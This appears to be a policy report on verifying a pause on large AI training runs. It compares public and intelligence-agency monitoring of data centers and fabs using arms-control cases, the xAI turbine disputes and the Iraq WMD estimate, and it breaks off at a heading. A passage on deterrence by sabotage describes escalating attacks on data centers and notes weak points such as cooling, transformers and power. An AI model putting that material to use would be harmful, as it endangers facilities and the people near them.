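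Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, told a Senate committee that the US government took over the project's funding in 1988. Two of the stations set up under the NRDC's agreement, at Obninsk and Arti, later became official stations for measuring Soviet tests under the treaty. Cochran put the uncertainty at about 15 percent once seismologists used data from nearby stations, down from a factor of two in 1974. He worked for the NRDC and wanted tighter limits on testing, but the other two assessments support his view that the accusations were mistaken.

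The project also depended on Soviet permission, and the Soviet leadership wanted publicity from it. In a decision published by George Washington University, the Communist Party ordered an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. Outside scientists invited by a government may collect excellent data, but the government decides where they can go and when they have to leave.

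Official secrecy made independent checking harder. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests in a joint experiment, and each gave the other the yields of five earlier tests. Two years later the United States still kept the results classified, although the Soviet Union already had them and did not object to publishing them. This prevented American researchers from checking their government's methods.

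Demands for better verification can also be a way to avoid an agreement. Cochran quotes Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan defence official, who wrote in 1988 that spending time on yield measurement experiments would make it easier to stave off a complete test ban. A government that opposed a compute pause could similarly insist that verification find every chip, which no system would do.

Small explosions remain hard to identify. US official Christopher Yeaw had "virtually no doubt" that a magnitude 2.75 event in 2020 was a Chinese nuclear explosion, according to IntelliNews' *US official confident China shook Kazakhstan with underground nuclear weapons test*. The international test-ban organisation recorded two small events 12 seconds apart but said it had too little data to determine what they were. China denies testing, according to Orda.kz's *Earthquake Recorded in Kazakhstan in 2020 May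 Have Been China's Nuclear Test*. Seismologists can easily verify a limit of 150 kilotons, but a complete ban leaves room for disputes like this one. Similarly, a ban on AI training runs above 10^27 FLOP would be easier to verify than a ban on those above 10^24 FLOP.

### Natanz and the dispute over who knew first

Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss an entire weapons program. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered one in Iraq that routine inspections had not revealed. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021). Iran had not signed such an agreement when an opposition group exposed its secret plant at Natanz.

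On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, named two secret nuclear sites at a press conference in Washington. It described one of them, at Natanz, as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, a small Washington research group, published commercial satellite images of Natanz that showed large underground halls, still uncovered, and identified the site as a probable enrichment plant. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and found about 160 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, already installed.

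It is unclear how far this was a public discovery. Later accounts say American intelligence had been watching Natanz before the press conference, and some journalists have reported that Israel gave the exiles their information. The group says it had its own sources in Iran. If an agency did supply the information, the exiles were passing on secret intelligence, and outsiders could not judge how the agency had obtained it.

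But anyone with a few thousand dollars could buy a picture of Natanz, see the underground halls and check the research group's analysis. That made the claim useful even to people who distrusted both the exiles and the United States. Inspectors still had to confirm that there were centrifuges inside.

Iran argued that its agreement with the IAEA required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. In June 2003 the IAEA made a clearer complaint, that Iran had failed to report some of its nuclear material, including uranium imported in 1991. A compute pause would need stricter reporting rules than the 180-day rule Iran cited. If owners had to declare a data center only shortly before installing chips, verifiers might find an enormous empty building and have no violation to report.

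### China's silos and Karber's warheads

In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, announced that China was building about 120 missile silos in the desert near Yumen. Eveleth had searched commercial satellite images for the inflatable domes that Chinese builders put over silos during construction. In July Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists described a second field near Hami, where construction had started only a few months before. A researcher at a US Air Force institute found a third in August. Together, the three fields contain more than 300 silos.

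This is the best example of researchers finding something large that a government had not announced. Unlike Epoch AI's search for Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, Eveleth's search did not start with a newspaper report. Eveleth knew what the domes looked like, and the desert contained few similar objects. Some people in China suggested that the sites were wind farms, and outsiders could check that against the images.

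The US government probably knew about the silo fields before the researchers did. US Strategic Command said that the public had discovered what it had been saying all along, and the Pentagon confirmed the three fields in its annual report on China that November. American officials had warned about China's nuclear growth without showing where it was happening. The researchers published the coordinates, which let everyone else check. But they could not see how many silos held missiles, and China might have meant to leave many empty.

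An earlier claim about China's arsenal was badly wrong. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University professor and former Pentagon official, published a study he and his students had compiled from Chinese television, websites and military documents. It described thousands of kilometres of military tunnels and suggested that China might have up to 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most estimates were in the low hundreds.

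Much of the tunnel network was real, and Chinese state media had reported on it. The figure of 3,000 warheads was not credible. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced it through Chinese websites to an unsourced internet post from the 1990s. Other critics pointed out that China had not produced nearly enough plutonium and enriched uranium for that many warheads. In 2012 the head of US Strategic Command said he believed China had several hundred, and in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s.

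Karber's critics asked whether there was enough of the scarcest material to make the claimed number of warheads, and chip accounting uses the same reasoning. Nobody can make a warhead without plutonium or enriched uranium, so that limit was firm. Limits on chips are looser because a new design can avoid a scarce part, as Huawei did with an AI chip that did not need scarce memory.

### How the cases compare

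| Case | Who found or claimed it | Who settled it | What outsiders could check | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | US intelligence, 1983 | Soviet admission, 1989 | Its location, from 1987 | Visitors saw no violation |
| Kumchang-ri tunnels | US intelligence, 1998 | US inspectors, 1999 | Very little | There was no reactor |
| Soviet test yields | US government, 1980s | Seismologists and congressional advisers | Seismic data, but not the classified yields | US estimates were too high |
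| Natanz plant | Exile group, 2002, perhaps with an agency's help | IAEA, 2003 | The buildings | The group misdescribed the plant |
| Chinese silos | Researchers, 2021 | Pentagon, 2021 | Number and location | No major error, but the contents were unknown |
| Chinese warheads | Karber, 2011 | Other researchers | His sources and China's nuclear material | The number was about ten times too high |

Six cases are far too few to show whether agencies or the public are more reliable. In four of them, somebody pointed to a suspect site, and three of those sites were real. Even if the four were a random sample, that result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent.

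The cases are also not a random sample. They are famous because they caused arguments, and intelligence agencies keep many of their successes secret. The set leaves out the agencies' best-known failure, their claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. It also can't include violations that nobody discovered, so it can't show how much cheating both public monitoring and the agencies missed.

These cases show that public monitors and intelligence agencies can both make serious mistakes, and that neither always corrects its own. Outside researchers rejected Karber's number within weeks because he had published his sources. Inspectors needed nine months to disprove the press reports about Kumchang-ri, and the American accusations about Soviet tests lasted for years. Letting others check a claim helps only if they can also get the evidence that would settle it.

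The two worst errors about hidden objects both involved tunnels. Analysts could see that somebody was digging, but they relied on assumptions about what the tunnels held. They could easily make the same mistake with data centers, because the building and the cooling equipment are visible but the chips are not.

Public evidence also did not replace official judgment. Ulrich and colleagues argue that only the governments that signed an agreement can decide whether someone has violated it, even though they are no longer the only ones monitoring compliance. The Krasnoyarsk visitors' view, for example, changed neither government's position.

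### Why chips are harder to count than silos

Missile silos are among the easiest military objects to monitor because they don't move, governments own them, and no other structure can be mistaken for one for long. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* argues that large-scale silo construction is now almost impossible to conceal, and proposes basing a new treaty on satellite monitoring. AI chips are harder to monitor because they sit indoors, mostly belong to companies, and have many legal uses.

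AI chips can also be moved quickly. A cluster of 10,000 H100s consists of about 1,250 servers, which would fit into a few dozen trucks. Negotiations over access to Kumchang-ri took months. North Korea could not have removed the tunnels there in that time, but a violator could easily clear out a data center. The cooling equipment and power connection might stay behind and justify suspicion, but inspectors would have no chips to count.

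Enrichment plants are a closer comparison. Centrifuges are modular, work indoors and use little power, and Göttsche and Glaser say centrifuge plants are the hardest nuclear facilities to detect by sampling the environment. Chips should be easier to detect in some ways, because very few companies can make advanced ones and 10,000 H100s use far more electricity than a plant that could enrich enough uranium for a bomb each year. But enrichment leaves uranium particles that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces, sometimes long after the work has stopped. A training run leaves no similar trace once its owner has removed the machines and erased the files.

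Private ownership of data centers both helps and hinders verification. Companies tell investors about them, which gives public monitors a source of information they did not have on the Soviet military. But companies also protect trade secrets, and a government might truthfully say it did not know what one of them was doing.

The negotiators of 1972 limited missile launchers because satellites could count launchers but not warheads. Both countries soon put more warheads on each missile while keeping to the limit on launchers. A compute pause could similarly limit large data centers instead of individual chips, but it would have the same loophole, since each new generation of chips lets a building of the same size do more computation.

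Verification that goes beyond satellites requires cooperation, and the United States and Russia now have less of it. New START, their last treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no option for renewal. It combined national technical means with data exchanges and on-site inspections, though Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired. Both countries can still photograph each other's silos, but the treaty's ban on interfering with the satellites that do this has lapsed. A compute pause would need a similar ban, which would also have to protect commercial satellites if public monitors were to play any part.

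## Does publishing fab and cluster locations help or harm enforcement?

Public monitors have to publish what they find, because otherwise nobody can check their work. An intelligence agency can show a suspect building's address to a handful of officials, while anyone can read Epoch AI's database, including the buildings' owners and people who might want to attack them. Whether publishing locations helps or harms a compute pause depends on which facts a monitor publishes and who learns them as a result.

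### What enforcers would gain

A public list would bring in observers whom agencies would not hire, such as neighbours who notice noise, lorries and new power lines. An engineer may spot that an analyst has mistaken one kind of cooling unit for another. Extra observers help most when they know different things. Researchers who all read the same permit would repeat its mistakes, but a resident who hears turbines at night has independent evidence.

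Publishing locations would also let other governments check the evidence. A pause led by the United States and China would depend on many other countries refusing to give a violator chips, equipment or loans, and most of them have no spy satellites. If the United States accused China of hiding a cluster but kept its evidence secret, officials in Brazil or Indonesia would have to take the accusation on trust or stay out of the dispute. If the coordinates were published, they could buy a recent satellite image and check the building and its cooling equipment.

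Whistleblowers need a public list of declared sites to check their workplace against. A technician who installs servers in a warehouse may not know whether the owner has declared it to the verifiers. If the list is secret, the technician has to risk losing a job, or in some countries going to prison, to report a site that may be legal. With a public list, the technician could quickly check first. The list would also spare inspectors many false alarms, because people could see that a suspicious building was already on it.

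Publication also creates common knowledge, which means that everybody knows a fact and knows that everybody else knows it. A government that learns of a violation privately can ignore it, perhaps because a trade deal matters more. Once a picture is public, that government knows that its legislature, allies and rivals have seen it too and will notice if it does nothing. The accused government has to offer an explanation that others can test, as some people in China did when they suggested that the silo fields were wind farms. But public evidence only makes denial harder. The Soviet Union did not admit the violation until two and a half years after a commercial photograph of the Krasnoyarsk radar appeared.

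### The gas turbines in Memphis

A dispute over air pollution at xAI's first large data center illustrates most of these mechanisms. In June 2024 the local Chamber of Commerce announced that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in Memphis, Tennessee. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives a timeline of what followed. The law center has fought the company throughout, so its account is partisan, but photographs support the main facts.

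Local officials had negotiated with xAI in private for months and said little about how the data center would get its electricity. Residents soon noticed gas turbines on the site. On 1 August the law center asked the county health department for any permits, and the department found none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

On 9 April the law center published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis then said that only 15 were running. The law center arranged another flight with a thermal camera, and the images of 24 April showed more than 30 running. Hundreds of people came to a public hearing the next day, and everyone who commented opposed the permit.

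In June the law center gave xAI formal notice that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, intended to sue. Its timeline says that xAI eventually removed all the turbines without permits. A satellite image from 1 July still showed at least 24 turbines, according to a press release from the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025). The county approved 15 on 2 July.

Monitors could use the same steps to check a declared data center under a pause. Residents supplied the first lead, and the permit application provided a number to compare with the photographs. When an official offered a new explanation, the thermal images contradicted it within about two weeks. None of this would have been possible if the address had been secret.

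It was still slow compared with AI training. The 100,000 H100-equivalents already running in Memphis by early September 2024 could have reached 10^27 FLOP at half speed by late April 2025, about when the thermal images appeared, and removing turbines after that would not have undone the training.

Publicity also failed to stop xAI from doing much the same thing in the next state. In July 2025 an affiliate, MZX Tech, bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, near xAI's second data center, Colossus 2. The NAACP says the companies installed turbines there without permits between August and December (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The first public sign was neighbours' complaints about noise in November. Journalists later filmed the plant with a thermal drone for Floodlight's *A different set of rules*.

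The NAACP warned xAI in February 2026 that it would sue over 27 turbines. xAI then brought in six more, according to *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, a statement by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) cites a *Mississippi Today* report that there were 57 turbines by June.

Through these counts, the smog lawsuit also gave outsiders a rough minimum for the electricity supply of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. The first 27 turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts. If Colossus 2 had chips like those at Abilene and no other source of power, that would support roughly 440,000 to 510,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei's Horinger site implies about 1.2 million at Colossus 2 by November. The gap is unsurprising, since xAI had added turbines and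 a data center can also draw power from the grid.

The lawsuit also showed how a government might try to stop such scrutiny. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, partly on national security grounds. Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, reports that a Defense Department official supported the request by disclosing that American forces had used xAI's Grok model in attacks on Iran. He said Grok had helped them deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in four days, and that closing the power plant would reduce xAI's capacity to train later versions.

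The court refused on 19 October, finding that no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act would let the government end a citizens' lawsuit by itself, as quoted in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines were not exempt from permits as "mobile sources". Her ruling lets the case continue without deciding its outcome.

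The residents could go to court because the Clean Air Act allows private groups to sue polluters. If an agreement on AI chips had no similar provision, photographs of a violation might produce only bad publicity, which was not enough in Southaven.

### Could a public list guide attacks?

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data center facilities in the Middle East. Amazon confirmed structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from the fire suppression systems, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the facility in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

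The strikes show that data centers can be targets in a war, but they are much weaker evidence that public lists help attackers. Brookings' account doesn't suggest that Iran relied on one, and it describes data centers as costly to conceal. A government that can send drones across the Gulf can also buy satellite images or pay someone to drive past a building.

Publishing a location adds to the danger only if an attacker wants to hit the site, has the means, and could not have found it otherwise. A capable state could usually find a large site without help. A small armed group or a lone saboteur might not, and would find it easier to damage the equipment around a building than to destroy the building itself. Brookings notes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. An annotated picture of a substation would therefore help such an attacker more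 than an address would, and monitors could often leave it out of what they publish.

The explanation in Iran's state media also suggests that attackers may care more about what a building is used for than where it is. If so, the Defense Department's statement about Grok could have done more than any satellite picture to make xAI's data centers attractive targets.

Large sites are visible anyway, but outsiders have little chance of finding a cluster below about 10 megawatts from images, so publishing its address would reveal something new. Under the strictest draft's 16-chip limit, even three servers in an ordinary office would need monitoring. Such sites would be more likely to attract burglars than a foreign air strike, and a complete public list could contain a great many of them until the owners moved their chips.

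Keeping fab locations off a public list would hardly reduce the risk of an attack, though an attack could do enormous damage. There are few fabs, everyone in the industry knows where the important ones are, and they take years to build, so they appear in many satellite images.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think it is useful for data centers to be vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

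They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI strong enough to dominate the rest, or one that the rival might lose control of. It would sabotage the project first. Each state would expect this and so hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

- Spies penetrate the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
- Hackers or insiders quietly spoil a training run or make its GPUs fail more often.
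- Open cyberattacks disable data centers or power plants.
- Missiles or other weapons destroy them.
- The conflict spreads to many data centers or to targets unrelated to AI.

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that anyone could avoid sabotage by building underground, because this could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center and would leave the project open to hackers and insiders.

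Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But the threat of sabotage could also help enforce a binding pause. A government would have less reason to build a forbidden cluster if it expected rivals to sabotage it, though the rivals would have to be able to find the cluster first.

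This argument supports openness between rivals but only weakly supports publication, because a state planning sabotage can know where the chips are without the public knowing too. Publication might strengthen the deterrent slightly by removing any hope that the rival has failed to notice a site. But an owner who saw a covert site's address in a public database could move the chips before inspectors or saboteurs arrived.

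A list of large data centers would also be a poor guide to which ones to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections and other transparency measures partly so that rivals can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service, which overhead imagery cannot do. They suggest that AI systems could examine a developer's code on site and report only whether it complied. American agencies were wrong about the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, and an inspection resolved the mistake, whereas a policy of sabotage might have led to war.

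The threat of sabotage could also encourage the cheating it is meant to prevent. A government whose known clusters are all exposed has a good reason to keep a hidden one in reserve. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings against fortifying data centers, modelled on the 1972 limits on missile defence, but a hidden cluster would be harder to detect than a fortified one. They also want large data centers far from cities, so that any attack would kill fewer people. Remote sites would be easier to find, even if nobody published their locations.

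### Concealment and lost sources

Site owners and government officials can read what public monitors publish about them. If researchers explain that they found a site by its rows of cooling fans, the next owner may choose equipment without visible fans. If they explain that they found it through a government tender that named the chips, officials may stop naming chips in tenders.

Epoch AI withholds some data because of the second danger. Its older database of GPU clusters, which is separate from its list of large data centers, hides the names of Chinese systems and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) says this is to protect its public sources and make owners less likely to remove information. Epoch AI did this after reports that increased coverage by American think tanks had made China less open. It may still give trusted researchers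 the full data.

Because of the rounding, a published figure of 10,000 chips could mean anything from 9,500 to just under 15,000. Outsiders could still add up many clusters to get a rough total, but they could not identify a particular cluster or check whether it was above a legal threshold.

For example, Tom's Hardware reports that Bloomberg reviewed Chinese investment documents, tenders and filings and found plans for data centers with 115,000 of Nvidia's restricted Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. About 80,500 of them were intended for a single county in Xinjiang. If 80,500 H100s worked together at half speed, they would reach a ban's threshold of 10^27 FLOP in about nine and a half months. Satellite images could not have shown the number and type of chips planned before they were installed. The plans do not prove that the buyers ever obtained the chips, but a verifier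 would want to know about the plans.

Suppose documents like these reveal ten sites a year, and publishing the locations leads officials to cut off access to the documents after the first year. The monitors would find ten sites. If they kept the locations secret for five years, they would find fifty, but other governments couldn't check their work and whistleblowers couldn't use it. Secrecy therefore makes most sense for a source that will keep producing new leads and that its owner can easily shut off.

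Physical evidence is harder to hide than documents. Officials can quickly edit a tender, but a 100-megawatt cluster still has to get rid of its heat. Epoch AI's decision to name Huawei's Horinger data center therefore seems consistent with its caution elsewhere. Huawei could not easily hide the cooling towers, and the site was already public, so naming it revealed no sensitive source.

Publication also exposes open countries more than closed ones. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that its cluster database covered 43 percent of Meta's computing power but only about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia had designed for sale in China. Public monitors get much of their information from American permits, investor reports and lawsuits. Anyone who judged compliance by the number of public accusations might therefore conclude that the United States was the worse offender. Under a pause, governments might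 close their records to avoid this exposure. An agreement could counter this by requiring every party to publish the same minimum facts.

### When publicity encourages others to cheat

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicising violations can also encourage other countries to cheat. A government may comply partly because it believes that others do, and it may stop if it learns that they don't.

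Suppose six countries have joined a pause and one is secretly cheating. A second country would leave if it learned of a single violator. The third could tolerate one violator but not two, the fourth two but not three, and so on. While the cheating stays secret, five countries comply. Once somebody publishes it, the second country leaves, which makes the third leave, and so on until all five have left. If the second country could tolerate one violator, publication would change nothing. These thresholds are invented, and in practice nobody would know them, so it would be very hard to predict what an accusation would do.

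Secrecy would not help much if the two most important parties were the United States and China. Each would watch the other with its own agencies, and either could leave the pause after discovering a violation, even if the public didn't know about it. Keeping a violation quiet would mainly affect smaller countries, though it might also give the violator time to correct a mistake without humiliation.

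The penalty for a violation matters more than the publicity. The other parties will be deterred if they see a violator lose its chip supply within weeks, but they will learn that cheating is safe if they see a year of argument and no penalty. The dispute over xAI's turbines in Memphis was closer to the latter. Residents exposed what they regarded as a violation. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, the county's permit decision in July 2025 then allowed any company to run turbines without a permit as long as they were "temporary". The Environmental Protection Agency contradicted the county's view six months later, when xAI was already running turbines in Mississippi.

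A public monitor has some reason to worry about accusing a government that nobody is prepared to punish. But hiding a violation would make it harder to build support for a penalty, and it might come out later anyway. Other countries would then have two reasons to leave the pause, the violation and the cover-up.

### How much transparency can a deal survive?

The arguments about attacks, sabotage and concealment all involve a conflict that political scientists have studied in other kinds of arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that states so often waste money on arms races, when both sides could save it by agreeing to limits, because often no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

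The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which summarises a talk by Jane Vaynman, explains that the information a rival needs to check an agreement may also reveal other military capabilities or targets. For example, an inspector who counts the chips in a data center also learns where its power supply enters.

Coe and Vaynman model this formally and prove when a deal can hold. In the main version only one state can arm, and their online appendix extends the results to two states. A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows the basic logic.

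Suppose that a government would gain 10 points by secretly breaking a compute pause and lose 15 if someone caught it. If *p* is the chance of being caught, its expected gain from cheating is:

10 × (1 − *p*) − 15 × *p*

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once *p* reaches 40 percent. Suppose also that the pause is worth 6 points to the government, because it no longer has to race. It will accept the monitoring only if the harm to its security is less than 6 points. Publishing a fact does twice as much harm as showing it to the rival alone, since terrorists, thieves and other states can then read it too. For now, assume publication does not improve the chance of catching a violation.

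| What the government reveals | Chance of catching a violation | Expected gain from cheating | Security cost if only the rival sees it | Security cost if public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Site locations | 35% | 1.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Locations and capacity | 50% | −2.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Locations, capacity, every chip and its workload | 80% | −10 | 9 | 18 |

The only arrangement that works is for the government to show the locations and capacity of its sites to its rival, at a security loss of 4, and to no one else. If it reveals less, cheating remains profitable. Revealing everything would also make cheating unprofitable, but no government would agree to it because the lost security would outweigh the benefit of the pause.

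The result changes if publication helps outsiders detect violations. Suppose a public list of locations lets neighbours, researchers and whistleblowers raise the chance of catching a violation from 35 to 45 percent. The expected gain from cheating falls to −1.25, and the security cost of 4 is still below 6. Publishing locations would then be enough, without revealing capacity. In this example, the case for publication depends entirely on whether outsiders raise the chance of detection by at least five percentage points, and nobody has measured their effect for AI chips.

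Harsher penalties would also help. If a violator lost 30 points instead of 15, cheating would no longer be worthwhile at a 25 percent chance of detection, and exchanging locations privately would be enough. Governments that agreed on severe penalties would therefore need to reveal less. A pause with weak penalties would need monitoring so intrusive that perhaps no one would accept it.

AI chips are poorly suited to this kind of bargain. According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), civilian uses do not rule out an agreement, since every modern arms control deal has limited something with at least some civilian value. The paper argues that the prospects depend on how easily others can distinguish military from civilian use, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Monitors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access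 exposes more secrets when the technology is widely integrated.

AI computing does badly on both counts, because outsiders cannot tell forbidden training from ordinary use by looking at a building, and the same companies serve both civilians and armies. In the Mississippi case, the Pentagon official stated that users of one military system that includes Grok processed nearly two billion tokens, or pieces of text, each day on a top-secret network. A foreign inspector trying to rule out forbidden training at such a company might unintentionally come close to military secrets.

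If Vaynman and Volpe are right, developers could also make agreement easier by keeping military work in separate buildings. Verifiers could then see more of the civilian buildings with less risk of exposing military work. The military buildings would still have to count towards the limit, because otherwise they would be the obvious place to cheat.

### Which facts are worth publishing?

The best facts to publish are those that rivals can already discover but that neighbours, smaller governments and whistleblowers often can't. The locations of fabs and large clusters fit this well. Publishing them tells an enemy state little that is new and lets many more people notice a building that is missing from the list.

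Whether to publish fab output is harder to judge. Reliable totals would remove much of the guesswork from chip accounting and could have settled the dispute over Huawei's output in 2025. But competitors could learn about a company's costs from detailed yield figures, and the United States could learn which of its export controls were hurting China most. China would have good reason to refuse to publish those figures while the controls remained.

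Enforcers need to know a site's capacity because it determines whether the site could break a limit. An attacker could use the same information to identify the most important site. Public monitors can often estimate a large site's capacity to within a factor of two, so publishing a rounded figure for such a site would add little risk.

A register of individual chips would be more useful for finding hidden chips than any list of buildings. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with sales records to see which chips were missing. If the register were publicly searchable, buyers of used hardware could avoid smuggled chips, and technicians could check the servers they work on. But thieves could look up where valuable hardware was, and violators could learn which chips the verifiers had lost track of.

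Workload data are the least suitable for publication. Verifiers need them to tell training from ordinary use, but publishing them could reveal how a company builds its models, who its customers are and what the armed forces are doing. Most of the public could not interpret them anyway. The ratings in the table are judgments based on the evidence above and apply to large sites unless the entry mentions a small one.

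| Type of information | Value to enforcement | Risk if public |
|---|---|---|
| Fab site | Moderate: outsiders can watch for expansion, but not see output | Low: the important fabs are already well known |
| Fab output | High: it gives the total for chip accounting | Moderate for totals, high for yields and production details |
| Cluster site | High: anyone can spot a site missing from the list | Low for large sites, higher for small ones that images would miss |
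| Cluster capacity | High: it shows whether a site could break the limit | Moderate: it shows attackers which sites matter most |
| Individual chip registry | Very high: it reveals which chips are missing | High: it helps thieves and shows violators what verifiers have missed |
| Workload | Very high: it separates forbidden training from permitted use | Very high: it exposes trade secrets, customers and military work |

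## What happens to accountability if only intelligence agencies verify?

Some of the information most useful for enforcing a compute pause, such as a register of individual chips or what each cluster is running, is too risky to publish. If only intelligence agencies held that information, a few officials would decide in secret who had cheated.

If only intelligence agencies verify a pause, a government could use a secret finding of a violation to justify sanctions, sabotage or even war, and its citizens could not check whether the finding was true. It could also hide a violation, perhaps because it wanted a trade deal with the violator or because its own armed forces were responsible. Voters could punish the government for either only if they learned what it knew.

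This creates five separate problems, and solving one may leave the others untouched:

- Citizens and other governments cannot check the evidence.
- Leaders may press analysts for a particular answer, or analysts may guess which answer would please them.
- Few legislators see the evidence, and those who do usually cannot discuss it.
- Agencies may have to judge AI projects that they or their armed forces use.
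- A search for hidden chips may lead a government to watch its own population more closely.

### The case for war in Iraq

In 2002 the Bush administration argued that Iraq was hiding weapons that the UN had banned after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors had left in 1998, so most of the newer evidence came from intelligence agencies. The American agencies had never devoted a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, to these weapons. Senators asked for one in September 2002, and the agencies finished it in about three weeks instead of the usual several months.

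The secret estimate of 1 October stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Three days later the CIA published an unclassified version. The table compares the two versions, using the texts in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

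| Subject | Secret estimate | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 tons | Probably "a few hundred" tons |
| Biological weapons | "We judge" that all key parts of the program are active | All key parts of the program are active |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies think they are for enriching uranium, but the Energy Department disagrees | Most specialists think so, but "some" disagree |
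| Drones | Probably for biological weapons, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably for biological weapons |
| Biological attack on the United States | Iraq might attempt one if its regime feared for its survival, or for revenge | Iraq could deliver biological weapons "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. The official responsible for the public version said he had avoided "we" purely for style, because he did not know which body would be named as its author. According to a committee aide cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, neither CIA director George Tenet nor the official who oversaw the estimate knew who had inserted the phrase about the US homeland.

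The word "most" was also misleading in the case of the tubes, because the four agencies that analysed evidence from every kind of source split two against two. There was a majority only when two agencies that mainly collect intelligence were added. Officials said they had left out the dissenters' names so that Iraq would not learn that a cover story about rockets sounded credible.

A government that accused a rival of hiding AI chips would have the same worry. If it admitted that some of its analysts thought the building was a bitcoin mine, the owner would know which excuse to use. But in 2002, keeping such disagreement secret also prevented the public from learning that the Energy Department's nuclear experts thought the tubes were probably for something else.

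Congress voted on the Iraq war about ten days after the agencies finished their 92-page estimate. Members could read all of it before the vote, but few did. Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, cites a *Washington Post* report that no more than six senators read past the five-page summary. In a later survey, 22 said they had read the whole estimate, though Jackson suspects that number is inflated. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, did read it, and said its dissents and conditions led him to vote against the war. More readers might not have changed the result, because even the sceptics at the State Department saw signs of a limited nuclear effort.

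### What the inspectors found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. By the end of February 2003, they had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, all without notice, according to a United Nations press release (2003). The IAEA had carried out another 218 inspections at 141 sites by early March.

On 7 March the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his teams had found no evidence of mobile weapons laboratories and no underground chemical or biological plants. He said they needed months to finish. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear program or tried to import the tubes to enrich uranium. The inspectors had not relied on Iraq's word. They had found that one type of Iraqi missile could exceed the permitted range of 150 kilometres, and were supervising the destruction of dozens. The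 invasion began on 20 March.

An outside check also exposed a forgery. After President Bush said in January that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, UN officials asked for the evidence. The CIA gave them documents about a supposed deal with Niger, and by early March the officials had announced that the documents were fakes. The CIA agreed, according to KSL's *US releases part of CIA report on Iraq*. The agency had known the documents' contents for months and had included the claim in the secret estimate, with a note that it was unconfirmed.

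Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that neither the agencies nor the administration appears to have reassessed the estimate after the inspectors returned. All of the estimate's evidence dated from before their return.

The secret estimate was wrong too, so secrecy explains only part of the failure. A citizen who had read all 92 pages would have found more doubt, but would not have learned that the weapons did not exist. The inspectors came much closer to the truth because they could visit the sites, and the forgery was discovered because the CIA handed over the documents themselves. Publishing an agency's conclusions would therefore help less than letting outsiders examine evidence or enter buildings.

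### Five years of inquiries

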